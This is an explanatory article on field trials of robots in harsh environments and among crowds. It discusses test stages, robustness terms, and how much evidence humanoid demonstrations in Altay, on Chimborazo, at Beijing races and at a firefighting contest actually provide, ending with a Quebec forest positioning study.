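# Field trials of robots and AI agents in harsh environments and among crowds

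## What a field trial is and what it adds to laboratory tests

A field trial tests a whole system in the kind of place where it is meant to work, under conditions that the testers do not fully control. Engineers run field trials on delivery robots, driverless cars and planetary rovers, and recently on AI agents, which are programs that act on their own in a shop or on the internet. A field trial normally comes late, after a series of indoor tests. It is slow and expensive, but it can reveal faults that did not appear indoors.

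Both kinds of testing take place in Beijing E-Town, a district where a robotics centre opened a small-scale factory for humanoid robots in January 2026. According to the Beijing government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026), workers test each part for one to three hours, and every assembled robot must then complete a two-hour endurance run. A reporter who visited the factory for Huanqiu's *人形机器人也得先靠“手搓”!在北京,机器人生产机器人* (roughly, "Humanoid robots also have to start out hand-made") saw driverless delivery vehicles in the same district sharing a lane with bicycles and electric bikes. Engineers can choose the floor, temperature and length of a run indoors, but they can't control when it rains or when a cyclist swerves in the cycle lane.

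A two-hour run takes about one battery charge. An executive of the robot maker AgiBot said in the Hangzhou government's *Yearender* (2026) that most humanoids run for two to three hours per charge. The run is a sensible check for bad assembly but weak evidence of endurance. Engineers often express endurance as the mean time between failures, the average working time from one breakdown to the next. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025) is a draft standard for measuring it. Suppose breakdowns happen at random, on average once every $M$ hours. The chance of surviving a two-hour run is then $e^{-2/M}$. With $M = 10$ this is 82%, so a robot that breaks down every ten hours on average still passes about four times out of five.

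A thousand robots running for two hours each would total 2,000 robot-hours, enough for a decent estimate of $M$ if someone published how many robots failed. The Beijing government doesn't give that count, and even if it did, two hours on each new robot would not show the effects of wear. Reporting this count also distinguishes a trial from a demonstration, which shows that a system can do something at least once but not how many attempts and failures it took.

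### The steps before deployment

Teams usually take several steps between designing a machine on a screen and running it on a pavement. Not every project includes all the steps, and teams move back and forth between them.

In a simulation, every condition is a number in a file, so developers can fix all of them, change one, and run the same scene ten thousand times. But the results can't reflect a condition that nobody put in. Planthaber, Frese and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Planetary Exploration*, describe a rover that their institute, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, built with a five-joint arm. Five joints should have been more than enough, but on uneven ground the arm could not correct for tilt, because in its usual grasping pose two joints turned sideways and three up and down. The team found this obvious in hindsight but had missed it until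 the outdoor tests. A simulation with a level floor would not have revealed it either. For driverless cars, a June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of UN vehicle rules under development, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

A climate chamber is a closed room in which engineers set the temperature and often the humidity. Huanqiu reports that testers at the Beijing factory want to know how long a robot lasts in the cold and whether it can bear heat. A chamber lets them test both, one temperature at a time. Outdoors, a robot can face several conditions at once. In *One year in a forest*, an account of a half-tonne ground vehicle in subarctic Quebec, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) say that unusual temperatures combined with heavy vibration caused the battery failures that cut three outings short. A chamber that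 cools a stationary robot would not produce that combination.

Standard test apparatus makes it possible to test robots in motion, with the same ground for each one. The standards body ASTM International publishes test methods for the ground robots that emergency responders and soldiers use. In its *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023), the robot drives figures of eight or zigzags over a lane of wooden ramps, each tilted 15 degrees, until its battery is empty. The operator sits out of sight and hearing of the robot. The lane comes in four sizes, with clearances from 240 cm, for open public places, down to 30 cm, for ducts and the gaps in collapsed buildings. The results are distance, running time and efficiency, in that order of importance, and they are valid measurements of endurance only if at least 90% of the attempted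 laps succeed. Any help counts as a fault and spoils the lap, including a spoken hint or tightening the safety rope to save the robot from a fall.

This is a better endurance test than a fixed two hours because it measures how far the robot travels, not just whether it passes. The ramps are also cheap enough for anyone to build, so teams in different countries can compare robots if they use the same terrain, lane width and path. But the score depends on both the robot and its driver, and plywood ramps can't reproduce conditions such as mud. To address the second problem, ASTM International suggests measuring a baseline under controlled conditions, then using the same ramps in a training exercise to see how far performance drops when light, weather, radio and GPS vary.

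An analogue site is a place on Earth that engineers choose because it resembles the surface of the Moon or a planet. Planthaber and colleagues point out that trying out a rover on the Moon itself would be so complex that it would be the mission rather than a test. They have used a volcanic crater on Tenerife, 15 metres deep with slopes of up to 40 degrees, as a substitute for a crater near the Moon's pole. They have also used the Utah desert, where a hard crust covers softer material, as a substitute for Mars. The sites match only the traits the team selected, and gravity is still the Earth's. The satellite link from Utah to the control room in Bremen had delays of up to 20 seconds, longer than the roughly 2 seconds for a direct link to the Moon. The team also had to retune most of the software's adjustable settings on arrival, and expects to do the same on a real mission regardless of the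 results of analogue tests. The equivalent for cars is a closed course, where testers script the traffic and a dummy pedestrian steps out on cue.

A supervised field trial has no script, and the machine faces whatever weather, ground and traffic there are that day. As in scripted tests, engineers are there the whole time with tools, spare parts and a good sense of when the machine is about to make a mistake, so the trial cannot show how the system would do without them.

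A limited public pilot has a smaller crew and admits customers, within a fixed area, at fixed hours or with a small fleet. (The word has a different meaning at the Beijing factory, whose head, Liu Yizhang, describes its pilot phase in TVB News' *Beijing launches humanoid robot platform* (2026) as the stage between a prototype and mass production.) A public pilot also affects bystanders, who never enrolled in it. It cannot show how the system would perform in another city or season, and it will probably miss rare events. UN regulators seem to assume as much, since their new rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

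### Limits, helpers and stops

A system's operating conditions are the range of terrain, weather, light, traffic and people that its makers say it is meant to handle. For a delivery robot, they might be paved footpaths, daylight, no snow, and crowds thin enough to walk through without touching anyone. For vehicles, this range is called the "operational design domain". A success or failure inside the stated range is a different finding from one outside it. Boxan and colleagues write that many field failures happen when conditions push a system outside its working assumptions, which its designers may never have written down.

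An intervention is any moment when a person takes over, carries, restarts or corrects the system during a trial. Examples include lifting a robot over a kerb and remotely selecting a lane for a car that cannot choose one itself. A map of a ten-kilometre run looks much the same whether the system needed thirty interventions or none.

A safety operator watches a system under test and can stop it or take control. The operator may be an engineer behind the wheel of a self-driving car, for example, or someone who walks behind a robot with a wireless stop button. The requirements in draft EU guidelines for test permits, included in a presentation from the Flemish government (2024), include permanent human supervision, a risk assessment and information on the operational design domain.

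A safe stop is the state a system enters when it cannot continue, and it is meant to put nobody at risk. A walking robot with a low battery might crouch and lock its joints. What counts as safe depends on the place. A robot can cut its motors on a test ramp without endangering anyone, but a car that does so in the middle lane of a motorway creates a hazard. A draft amendment to the UN's regulation on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which seems to promise less.

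### Stress, disturbance and failure

Boxan and colleagues borrow terms from the mechanics of materials to describe what happens to a system under strain. Two of these terms mark the ends of a continuous scale. A disturbance is a short event that upsets the system, such as a collision or a slipping wheel. A stressor burdens the system for a long time, as winter or a street that is always busy would. Rain can be either, depending on how long it lasts.

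A fragile system fails soon after a disturbance or under stress, like a robot that steers by the edge of the path and starts to wander as snow covers the edge. If the failure comes without warning, the system is brittle, and Boxan and colleagues consider brittle systems the riskiest to deploy. A typical example is a program that works perfectly until a counter overflows and the program crashes. A robust system keeps nearly its normal performance. Navigation that only counts wheel turns and senses rotation is robust to snow hiding the road because it doesn't rely on seeing the road, though wheel slip easily disrupts it. A resilient system recovers after a disturbance, like a four-legged robot that falls, gets up and walks on at its old speed. Recovery ranges from elastic, where the error returns to its normal value, to plastic, where none of the damage goes away.

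To separate robust from fragile, Boxan and colleagues look at how the error grows while the stress lasts. If it grows more slowly than time passes, the system is robust. If it grows faster, the system is fragile. Growth exactly in step with time also puts a system in the fragile family, under the label "sensitive", because it keeps getting worse for as long as the stress lasts. One can write the error as $e(t) = c\,t^{a}$ and ask whether $a$ is below, at or above 1. The following numbers are invented, for three robots that are each one metre off course after an hour in the snow:

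| Hours under stress | Robust ($a = 0.5$) | Fragile, "sensitive" ($a = 1$) | Fragile, faster growth ($a = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| 8 | 2.8 m | 8 m | 64 m |

After half an hour, the robot with the fastest-growing error has the smallest error of the three, but by the end of a working day it is lost. Boxan and colleagues warn that a short assessment can make a fragile system look stable, and they ask for a long observation before anyone calls a system "robust" or "resilient". They offer these terms as a shared qualitative vocabulary rather than a strict classification of algorithms, because stressors and disturbances combine outdoors and nobody can cleanly fit an exponent to a single one.

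### Why field results are hard to repeat

An engineer who wants to know how a navigation program copes with sparser laser scans can thin out the scans step by step, hold everything else fixed and plot the error, which isolates the effect of one cause. Published comparisons usually average the error over a standard dataset, a figure Boxan and colleagues call the nominal performance. A field trial tests the program together with the sensors, battery, tracks, mounting brackets and crew, and several causes change at once. If the robot ends up in a ditch, the cause may be snow, low sun or a camera knocked askew by the last collision.

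For the same reason, nobody can repeat a field trial under identical conditions. Boxan and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, where the same code on the same data gives the same answer, from replicability, where independent studies confirm a finding. Field experiments serve replicability, but snow depth alone is not enough to specify a test. Their vehicle crossed 40 centimetres of fresh snow in November but spun its wheels in a similar depth of wet snow in April. Logistics also limit the number of attempts. Planthaber and colleagues describe permits, shipping containers, customs lists, generators, and evenings when it got dark before the experiment was done and the crew had to set everything up again the next morning.

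To compare programs fairly, researchers often record all the sensor data in the field and replay it later, so that every program gets the same input. Boxan and colleagues compared their navigation programs this way. Replay leaves out some of the difficulties of a field trial, however. People had driven the vehicle by hand in most of the runs, so a program's errors during replay could not steer it into a tree. Each program could also process every frame in order without the risk of falling behind. Replay is therefore between a laboratory test and a field trial, because it uses data from the forest but runs the programs under laboratory conditions.

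### Lasting, and adapting to people

Any trial, whether of a humanoid on a volcano or a software agent in a shop, raises two questions: does the system last, and does it adapt to people?

A robot that lasts in a harsh environment will not necessarily adapt well to people. Lasting depends mostly on batteries, joints, seals, sensors and software that does not degrade. Adapting to people means noticing them, guessing where they are going, giving way without freezing, and moving in ways they can anticipate. Unlike a boulder, a person who sees a robot may slow down, step aside, film it or stand in its way to see what happens, so the robot's behaviour changes the conditions of its own test.

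ASTM International's endurance test illustrates what a laboratory test can leave out. Its safety rules keep people outside the apparatus or at a safe distance, so even a perfect score doesn't measure how a robot behaves around pedestrians. The test also counts any assistance on the ramps as a fault. On a pavement, that rule would penalise a robot whenever a passer-by stepped aside for it, although stepping aside is ordinary courtesy and most human pedestrians would fail by the same standard.

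Moving well through a crowd also doesn't show that a robot can run for long without help. A robot might move smoothly among people for twenty minutes and then need an assistant to change its battery.

Endurance can be measured in hours or kilometres, but performance around people is better measured in encounters, because a thousand hours on empty streets at night may include very few. Suppose 300 children step in front of a robot and it reacts properly every time. Its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by the standard rule of thumb that with no failures in $n$ independent tries, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

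Robots need to be able to stop safely both in harsh environments and among crowds. If a robot runs out of charge on a mountain path, its crew has to walk out to it, but if this happens in the doorway of a crowded station, several hundred people have to get around it.

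## Humanoid robots on a snowfield, a volcano, a half-marathon and a fire-brigade course

In 2026, humanoid robots walked across a frozen field in north-western China and reached the top of a volcano in Ecuador, though people carried one most of the way up. Humanoid robots also ran a half-marathon in Beijing and tried to put out a fire at a fire brigade there. The walk and the climb were demonstrations, and each team chose what to publish. The race and the firefighting contest were closer to field trials because organisers set the course and anyone present could see which robots failed.

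### 130,000 steps in the snow

On 2 February 2026 the Chinese robot maker Unitree released a video of its G1 humanoid walking over a snowfield in Altay, a region of Xinjiang. The G1 is 1.27 metres tall and weighs 35 kg. According to heise's *Humanoid robot Unitree G1 trudges through ice and snow at -47.4 °C*, the robot took 130,000 steps at temperatures down to −47.4 °C, and its tracks formed the logo of the 2026 Winter Olympics on a field of 186 by 100 metres.

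Makers don't generally design humanoids for such cold. Unitree dressed the robot in a thermal jacket, insulated the batteries, put plastic covers over the sensitive joints and wrapped the feet and lower legs in film to keep the snow out. The robot used BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, to steer. Heise reported an accuracy of about 10 cm, while *China’s humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps* (Ngo, 2026) describes it as "centimeter-level".

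According to SlashGear's *China's Humanoid Robot Makes History With Solo Expedition In -53 Degrees*, the team had planned the route beforehand. The software therefore had to keep the robot upright on uneven snow and keep correcting its course towards the next point on the route. Both are achievements at that temperature. But an open field has a clear view of the sky and few obstacles, so "autonomous" here doesn't include navigating around obstacles or people.

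Ngo attributes the claim of a world first to the state broadcaster CCTV, and most of the other details come from Unitree. None of these reports gives the number of robots, falls, battery changes or failed attempts. They also omit how long the walk took and how much of it was near −47.4 °C, the lowest temperature.

Asia Business Daily adds that the robot covered about 100 km with no human intervention. Both claims look doubtful, because 100 km in 130,000 steps means 0.77 m per step, or 60% of the robot's height. People usually take steps of a little over 40% of their height, which would be about 0.53 m for someone as tall as the G1, and walking in snow tends to shorten the step. Since 0.77 m is close to an adult's step, perhaps someone converted the step count to a distance using a human stride.

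The size of the field gives another check. It has an area of 18,600 square metres, and dividing this by the distance walked gives the average spacing between tracks if they covered the entire field:

| Average step | Distance in 130,000 steps | Spacing of tracks over the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 39 km | 48 cm |
| 0.5 m | 65 km | 29 cm |
| 0.77 m | 100 km | 19 cm |

The logo filled only part of the rectangle, so the real tracks must have been closer together than this, or the robot must have walked the same lines repeatedly. It could have done so to make the lines easier to see from above, but 100 km still looks like a generous estimate.

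Battery life is a bigger problem for the claim of no intervention. The G1 has a top walking speed of about 7.2 km/h and runs for about two hours per battery. At top speed, 100 km would take 13.9 hours and at least seven batteries, or more if the cold reduced their capacity. Even if the distance is wrong, one battery could not have been enough, because 130,000 steps in two hours would be 18 steps per second. At a brisk three steps per second, the walk would take 12 hours. Heise writes that the robot did it "in one go" and also that the battery can be swapped during operation. Most likely, people came out to change batteries or several robots shared the work, in which case "no human intervention" could mean only that nobody steered.

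The video is good evidence that a G1 can walk in extreme cold with a jacket, insulated batteries and an unknown amount of help, which was not obvious beforehand. Heise goes further and concludes that Unitree has proven its technology can withstand the harshest thermal conditions. In January 2019 a University of Michigan team took Cassie, a two-legged robot built by Agility Robotics, outdoors at −22 °C to test its mechanics, electronics and batteries. According to Guinness World Records' *Lowest temperature endured by a bipedal robot*, Cassie paced back and forth for over an hour and then collapsed. The operators had expected the batteries to fail first, but found them at around 60% charge, and the cause of the collapse remained unclear.

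Cassie's walk was shorter and warmer, but in some ways it is the better test, because the team ran the robot until it failed and then checked the most likely cause. However, if breakdowns happen at random, a single breakdown after one hour is compatible with a mean time between failures anywhere between 16 minutes and about 40 hours (the 95% interval). To narrow that range, the team would have needed to repeat the walk, preferably with more than one robot.

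### Carrying a robot up Chimborazo

Another G1 went up Chimborazo, a volcano in Ecuador more than 6,000 metres high, on 5 June 2026. Geologic Dome, a conservation non-profit that the engineer Pablo Berlanga founded with Titania Freire, organised the climb and named the robot Pemba. The team wanted to test whether a humanoid's cameras, batteries and communications would work on a high mountain, with the aim of monitoring glaciers and wildlife in remote places. They gave Pemba warm clothing, enclosed protective covers and special feet, as OKDIARIO (2026) reports.

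In La Opinión's *Un robot humanoide apunta a hacer historia al escalar el Monte Everest*, Oswaldo Freire, a guide who has climbed Chimborazo more than a hundred times, says people carried Pemba for 80% of the ascent because the robot walks well only on slopes of up to 35 degrees. They took it apart to move it between camps and reassembled it on arrival. At the summit it danced, and it answered questions in a live broadcast over a Starlink satellite link.

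Freire does not say whether the 80% refers to distance, height or time. Wilkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Preparing to Climb Mount Everest*, describes a 16-hour trek on which the robot walked the sections with slopes under 30 degrees. If the 80% refers to time, Pemba walked for about three of those hours.

The two slope figures may be compatible, since Freire describes what the robot can do and Wilkins describes where it walked. But the difference matters for route planning, because a 30-degree slope rises 58 cm for every metre forward and a 35-degree slope rises 70 cm. A useful test would have recorded the number of attempts and falls at each steepness, on rock and on snow. La Opinión mentions marks on the robot from falls and weather, but not how many times it fell.

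The altitude is also uncertain. OKDIARIO notes that the project claims the robot reached the summit, at 6,263 metres, while the press release gives 20,312 feet, or 6,191 metres. Wilkins puts the summit at 20,564 feet, or 6,268 metres. All three figures are above 6,000 metres, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the record, but the press release's figure would put the robot more than 70 metres below the summit. A published satellite track would show whether it reached the top.

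A few hours before departure for the climb, the robot began to stagger. Robotics experts eventually found a small plastic part that prevents sudden movements during transport, and the robot walked normally once they removed it. The fault came from packing, moving and unpacking the robot, not from cold or altitude. An expedition has to do this at every camp, while a laboratory team may rarely do it. A checklist would prevent the fault.

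The team also worried that snow would interfere with the robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, but preliminary analysis suggests that the lidar collected good data. The climb is therefore modest evidence that sensors and communications can work above 6,000 metres, and much weaker evidence that the robot can walk there. Even so, Pemba's team disclosed more than Unitree did in Altay, because it reported roughly how much of the work people did.

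Berlanga's larger goal is Everest. He argues in *¿Un robot en el Everest?* (Prasai) that high mountains are the most demanding test bed available, with unstable ground, extreme cold, poor communications and little energy, and that a humanoid that works there will work almost anywhere. The argument has some merit for endurance. However, a robot has not yet shown that it can work in high mountains if people carry it over the steep parts, and an empty glacier has none of the difficulties of a crowded station concourse.

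Under the Everest plan, climbers would carry the robot up in pieces and reassemble it at various points between base camp, at 5,364 metres, and Camp IV, at 7,920 metres, where it would pick up small pieces of rubbish and collect environmental data. The team plans to use lubricants that don't freeze and heated compartments for the batteries, which can lose capacity below −20 °C. The robot would rely on satellite links lower down and operate without a connection higher up.

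Geologic Dome and a Nepali partner, Fourteen Peaks Expedition, originally proposed taking the robot to Everest in spring 2026, but Nepal had no rules for non-human expeditions. The Russian outlet Gazeta.ru's *В Непале могут запустить на Эверест китайского робота-гуманоида* (roughly, "Nepal may send a Chinese humanoid robot up Everest", 2026) cites Himal Gautam, the head of the tourism department, who told the Kathmandu Post that the ministry had instructed his department to draft a plan covering risks, fees and other matters. He said a permit would follow once the government adopted the main guidelines.

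It's unclear how existing rules would apply to a robot on Everest. In February Nepal's National Assembly passed a bill requiring Everest climbers to first climb a Himalayan peak of around 7,000 metres, partly to shorten the queues on the mountain. This requirement makes little sense for a robot that people carry in pieces in their packs. But the queues are a good reason to have some rule for robots, since a robot and its crew would affect other climbers if they blocked a narrow section.

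By August the organisers hoped for September or October. As of 12 August, OKDIARIO's sources could not confirm any change in the rules. No Everest attempt appears to have taken place by early October 2026.

### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Many robots ran the same course on the same day at the half-marathons in Beijing E-Town, the district with the pilot factory. At the first race, in April 2025, six of the 20 teams finished the 21.0975 km, according to Xinhua (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

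The half-marathon on 19 April 2026 had a field about five times as large as the previous year's. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (2026) counts 102 teams, five of them from abroad, and DIGITIMES's *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (2026) reports more than 300 robots. The course had slopes, tight turns, obstacle zones and, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), more than ten types of terrain. The winning robot, from the smartphone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging 25 km/h, compared with 8 km/h for the winner a year earlier.

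Most reports compared this time with the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon in March. Knowing who was steering is more useful for judging a robot. Autonomous teams made up about 40% of the field, according to CGTN (2026), and the other robots were remotely controlled. A remotely controlled robot still has to keep its own balance, but a person navigates for it.

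The organisers ranked autonomous and remotely controlled robots together and multiplied the remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2, which decided the race. A remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, as WYSU (2026) reports. Its adjusted time of 57 minutes and 59 seconds put it behind three autonomous Honor robots, which took about 50, 51 and 53 minutes. It would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat the winner. The factor of 1.2 is arbitrary, but it at least stops a team from winning simply because it has a skilled operator.

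Another kind of help did not count against the robot. In the final sprint, a robot called "Lightning" hit a barricade and fell, and staff adjusted it before it ran on and finished, according to China Youth Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026). That report calls it the winning robot, but CGTN uses the same name for the remotely controlled robot that crossed the line first, so it's not clear which of the two fell. In ASTM International's endurance test, such help would have invalidated the lap. A race with staff beside the course measures how quickly a robot and its crew can cover the distance together, which is reasonable to measure if the reports state how often the crew stepped in.

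The same applies to battery changes and replacement robots. A 50-minute run fits within a typical charge, although running at 25 km/h presumably drains a battery much faster than walking. The winning run of 2025 was long enough to use most of a charge even at a gentle pace. Two robots with the same finishing time could therefore have needed very different amounts of help.

In the April 2025 half-marathon, 30% of the 20 humanoid teams finished. If the teams were a random sample of the humanoids of that time, the 95% interval would be 12% to 54%, but they weren't, since teams chose to enter. The rate also describes the whole field, not any one robot. Unlike the winner's time, it shows that a humanoid on the course was more likely to drop out than to finish. A threefold increase in the winner's speed doesn't show whether that had changed by 2026, which depends on the number of finishers that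 year.

Robots and people both took part, and Fortune (2026) shows a robot starting next to human runners. Humanoid Guide's *Honor humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes* reports that the robots ran on a course parallel to the human one. There were barricades along at least part of it. The separation was sensible, because a humanoid that loses power falls over instead of stopping, and at 25 km/h it would fall some way forward. However, the race therefore did not test whether a robot can run among people. A humanoid also served as a traffic officer, directing participants with its arms and voice, as humanoids do for pedestrians in Hangzhou.

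The race probably tests cooling better than anything else. Motors that work hard for most of an hour get hot, and Honor's robot had a liquid-cooling system that the company largely developed itself. In PBS (2026), the Honor engineer Du Xiaodi suggests that the cooling and the sturdier structure could be useful in industrial robots. That seems plausible, since factory robots also have to shed heat for hours.

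### Fighting a fire in the rain

The World Humanoid Robot Games, which Beijing hosted for the second time in August 2026, included 21 "scenario" events in which robots did jobs instead of sports. For the firefighting event, the organisers moved from the model rooms of the previous year to the grounds of a real fire brigade. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, describes the set-up. Each of 23 teams had 30 minutes for three tasks:

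- Find two simulated hazardous substances, which the organisers had placed at random, and send pictures to the judges to identify them.
- Find three open valves of different types, also randomly selected, and close them.
- Locate the fire, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out.

White panels a little over waist height formed a maze, with "ruins" of brick and wood between them. Firefighters lit a fire in a barrel and watched whether the robots used the extinguisher correctly. The random placement matters because it prevents a team from programming a fixed path and replaying it. The robot in Altay set off with every step already planned, whereas these robots or their operators had to look for their targets.

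Beijing Daily's *机器人关阀门扑明火* (roughly, "Robots shut valves and put out open flames"; 2026) reports that the course was scored out of 300 points, with deductions for hitting a panel or leaving the permitted area. Teams could choose full autonomy or remote control, but a remotely controlled robot could get at most half the points for each task, a much heavier penalty than the 1.2 in the half-marathon. Judges had to approve each task before the robot could start the next one.

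Three of the 12 teams that competed on Sunday 16 August (25%) finished the challenge. If we again treat the teams as a random sample, the 95% interval is 5% to 57%. Beijing Daily's reporter, who covered both days of the contest, also found that few teams got as far as putting out the fire.

Most robots had little trouble finding the hazardous substances, which were represented by labelled cardboard boxes. The valves were harder, and the extinguisher was the hardest. One robot squatted beside the extinguisher, grabbed at the handle several times and then knocked the extinguisher over with its hand, which ended the attempt. The Tiangong team, whose namesake robot had won the 2025 half-marathon, completed only one of the three tasks.

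Because the tasks came in a fixed order, the overall result partly hides how the robots did on each one. Suppose that 90% of robots pass the first task, 60% of those pass the second and 46% of those pass the third. Then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.46, or about 25%, finish. Other combinations of pass rates give the same result, and a robot that fails at the valves is never tested with an extinguisher. A count of attempts and failures for each task would be more useful to a fire brigade than the ranking.

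It also rained, and the changing light made it harder for robots to recognise objects. Yang Liqi of the company UniX AI told Sun that this was one reason why several teams failed to complete their runs on Sunday morning. Sunlight and flames also disturbed the view in the virtual-reality headsets of operators who controlled robots remotely. The ranking partly reflects luck, because teams that drew a dry slot had an easier course.

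UniX AI's robot finished in time, though it was slow compared with a human firefighter. Its hand needed two attempts to line up with the target on the extinguisher. The team had anticipated this and programmed the robot to make up to three attempts, stopping if it detected white smoke, a sign of success. Without this check, the robot would sometimes spoil a success by repeating the movement.

AgiBot's G2 robot won the gold medal, and the Shanghai company led the medal table. The extinguisher weighed up to 5 kg, more than most humanoid grippers can hold, so AgiBot's engineers fixed a hook to the robot's wrist. The robot used it to lift the extinguisher and set it in a tilted holder on its base. City News Service's *Shanghai Robot Maker Leads Medal Table at World Humanoid Robot Games* reports that AgiBot entered mass-produced models, not machines built for the Games. The hook is a good solution,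 but it also shows how a contest can reward preparation for one known object, since the same hook might not fit a fire hose or an injured person.

A person seems to have been guiding the winning robot. Ziniu News' *消防应急，图书馆整理…* (2026) (roughly, "Fire emergencies, tidying libraries") explains how the G2 won and describes a virtual-reality system that turns an operator's body movements into commands for the robot. If AgiBot used it for the entire run, the G2 could have scored at most 150 of the 300 points, and no autonomous robot beat that. That would be more sobering than the finishing rate, and an organiser could confirm it by publishing each team's mode and score.

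### Why failures need counting

At the same Games, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with a best time of 21.50 seconds a year earlier. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metre relay, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). The sprint record describes the best run of the best robot, and doesn't show that passing a baton on a track 2.1 metres wide was harder than running fast in a straight line.

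A video can also be much weaker evidence than it looks if the number of attempts is unknown. A robot that falls once every five hours on average has a 6% chance ($e^{-14/5}$) of walking for 14 hours without a fall. If a robot did so on its only attempt, that would be fairly strong evidence that it falls less often than assumed. But over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is about 71% ($1 - 0.94^{20}$), and the video would look the same. There's no evidence that Unitree repeated the Altay walk until a run succeeded, but the published facts don't rule it out.

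A contest largely removes this problem. The organisers announce the date, teams enter beforehand, and a failed run counts even if nobody films it. Unlike a record, a contest has a known number of entrants, so a reader can calculate the success rate. Some gaps remain because teams decide whether to enter, most robots get only one or two runs, and the rules on help vary. To measure the reliability of one design, a maker would do better to run ten identical robots over the same course than to send one robot to ten contests.

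The organisers have a reasonable case for putting on a show anyway. In the rulebook for the first Games, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), the organising committee describes them as both a platform for display and a way to test robots in real scenarios. Zhao Weidong, a deputy director of the committee's office, told Sun that many of the simulated jobs may still be at an early stage but are a starting point and a source of data. Jin Chenran, whose Tiangong robot managed one task out of three, said that every real-world failure provides valuable data, such as why a robot failed to recognise an object or chose the wrong path.

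There is some evidence that teams learn this way. After the 2025 half-marathon, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center upgraded its robots' hardware and software to make them more stable, its research lead Guo Yijie says in Global Times' *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. He considers falls normal in competition, and the team trains its robots to get up again. A single success can also be informative if it shows that something is possible. It was reasonable to doubt that a small humanoid could walk at −47 °C before one did so in Altay.

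Teams mostly keep the data from their failures to themselves, and makers have good reasons to do so. When Berlanga was looking for a robot to take up Chimborazo, he found that "nobody" wanted to give him one, because companies feared for their image if it fell or broke down in the cold. A contest makes that risk easier to accept, because no single maker looks especially bad when nine out of twelve teams fail to finish on the same rainy Sunday, and the public still learns how many failed.

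## A ground vehicle in a subarctic forest for a year

From November 2024 to November 2025, a team at Université Laval in Quebec repeatedly took a half-tonne ground vehicle along the same six routes through a subarctic forest. Boxan and colleagues then used the 64 km of recordings to compare nine methods for working out a robot's position. They also counted how often the software failed and how often the vehicle got stuck or hit something.

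The trial tests position-finding more than full autonomy, because people drove most of the runs and the methods ran on recorded data. The exception is a short experiment in March 2025, when the vehicle drove itself along routes that people had shown it up to 113 days earlier.

Robots have trouble determining their position in subarctic forests. Tree canopies block satellite signals, snow settles on antennas, and there is often no mobile network for offloading computation. Forestry and mining vehicles mostly repeat fixed routes, so a robot that could reliably locate itself on a known route would already be useful.

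### Six routes in twelve visits

The site, Forêt Montmorency, lies north of Quebec City at an altitude of 600 metres and gets about six metres of snow a year. The routes range from a 300-metre paved loop to a 2,200-metre circuit of forest roads and a stone quarry. Two routes are entirely off-trail, one up steep slopes through dense vegetation and the other across boulders and a creek.

The team spent 35 days in the field, split into ten single days and five working weeks. Temperatures at the site ranged from −34 °C to 25 °C over the year, but the coldest field day was about −25 °C, so the trial doesn't show how the vehicle would perform at −34 °C. The vehicle, a Clearpath Warthog, carried a lidar, a spinning radar, cameras and motion sensors, and ran on tracks instead of wheels in winter.

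The team measured the vehicle's true position with three onboard satellite receivers and later corrected the data using a fixed station nearby. Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues (2026) report in *FoMo*, a paper on the dataset, that the measurements were accurate to centimetres in the open and tens of centimetres under trees. That is enough for this purpose, since an error of 3.6% over 200 metres is 7.2 metres.

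Driving all six routes on each of the twelve visits would have made 72 runs, but 60 took place. Battery faults prevented five, melting snow four, and access restrictions during the cross-country skiing season three. In April the vehicle was back on wheels and couldn't leave the roads, and on the two snowiest visits the team had to replace the steep route with an easier one. The averages therefore leave out some of the worst conditions, and spring had too little data to be included in the seasonal comparisons.

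### How a vehicle can find its position

The simplest of the nine methods is dead reckoning, which adds up the vehicle's own movements. Le Gentil, Lisus and Barfoot (2025), in *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?*, set out the steps for a car. A sensor on a wheel of radius $r$ produces $N$ ticks per turn, so after $n$ ticks the car has moved

$$d = \frac{2\pi r\,n}{N}.$$

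A gyroscope measures how fast the car is turning, and multiplying this by the time gives the change in heading. The program adds each small movement to the last position, in the direction of the current heading. Nothing corrects the result, so errors build up. A wheel that spins on ice adds distance the car never travelled, and a heading that is wrong by one degree puts the estimated position 3.5 metres to the side after 200 metres.

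The other methods also use the surroundings. A lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A typical program pairs each point with the nearest one in an earlier cloud, calculates the movement that brings the pairs closest together, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. Radar's radio waves pass through falling snow, fog and dust, but the radar in this trial scanned only a flat plane and gave a coarse picture. Camera methods typically pick out distinctive spots, such as corners with strong contrast, and follow them from image to image. With two lenses side by side, they can also estimate the distance to each spot.

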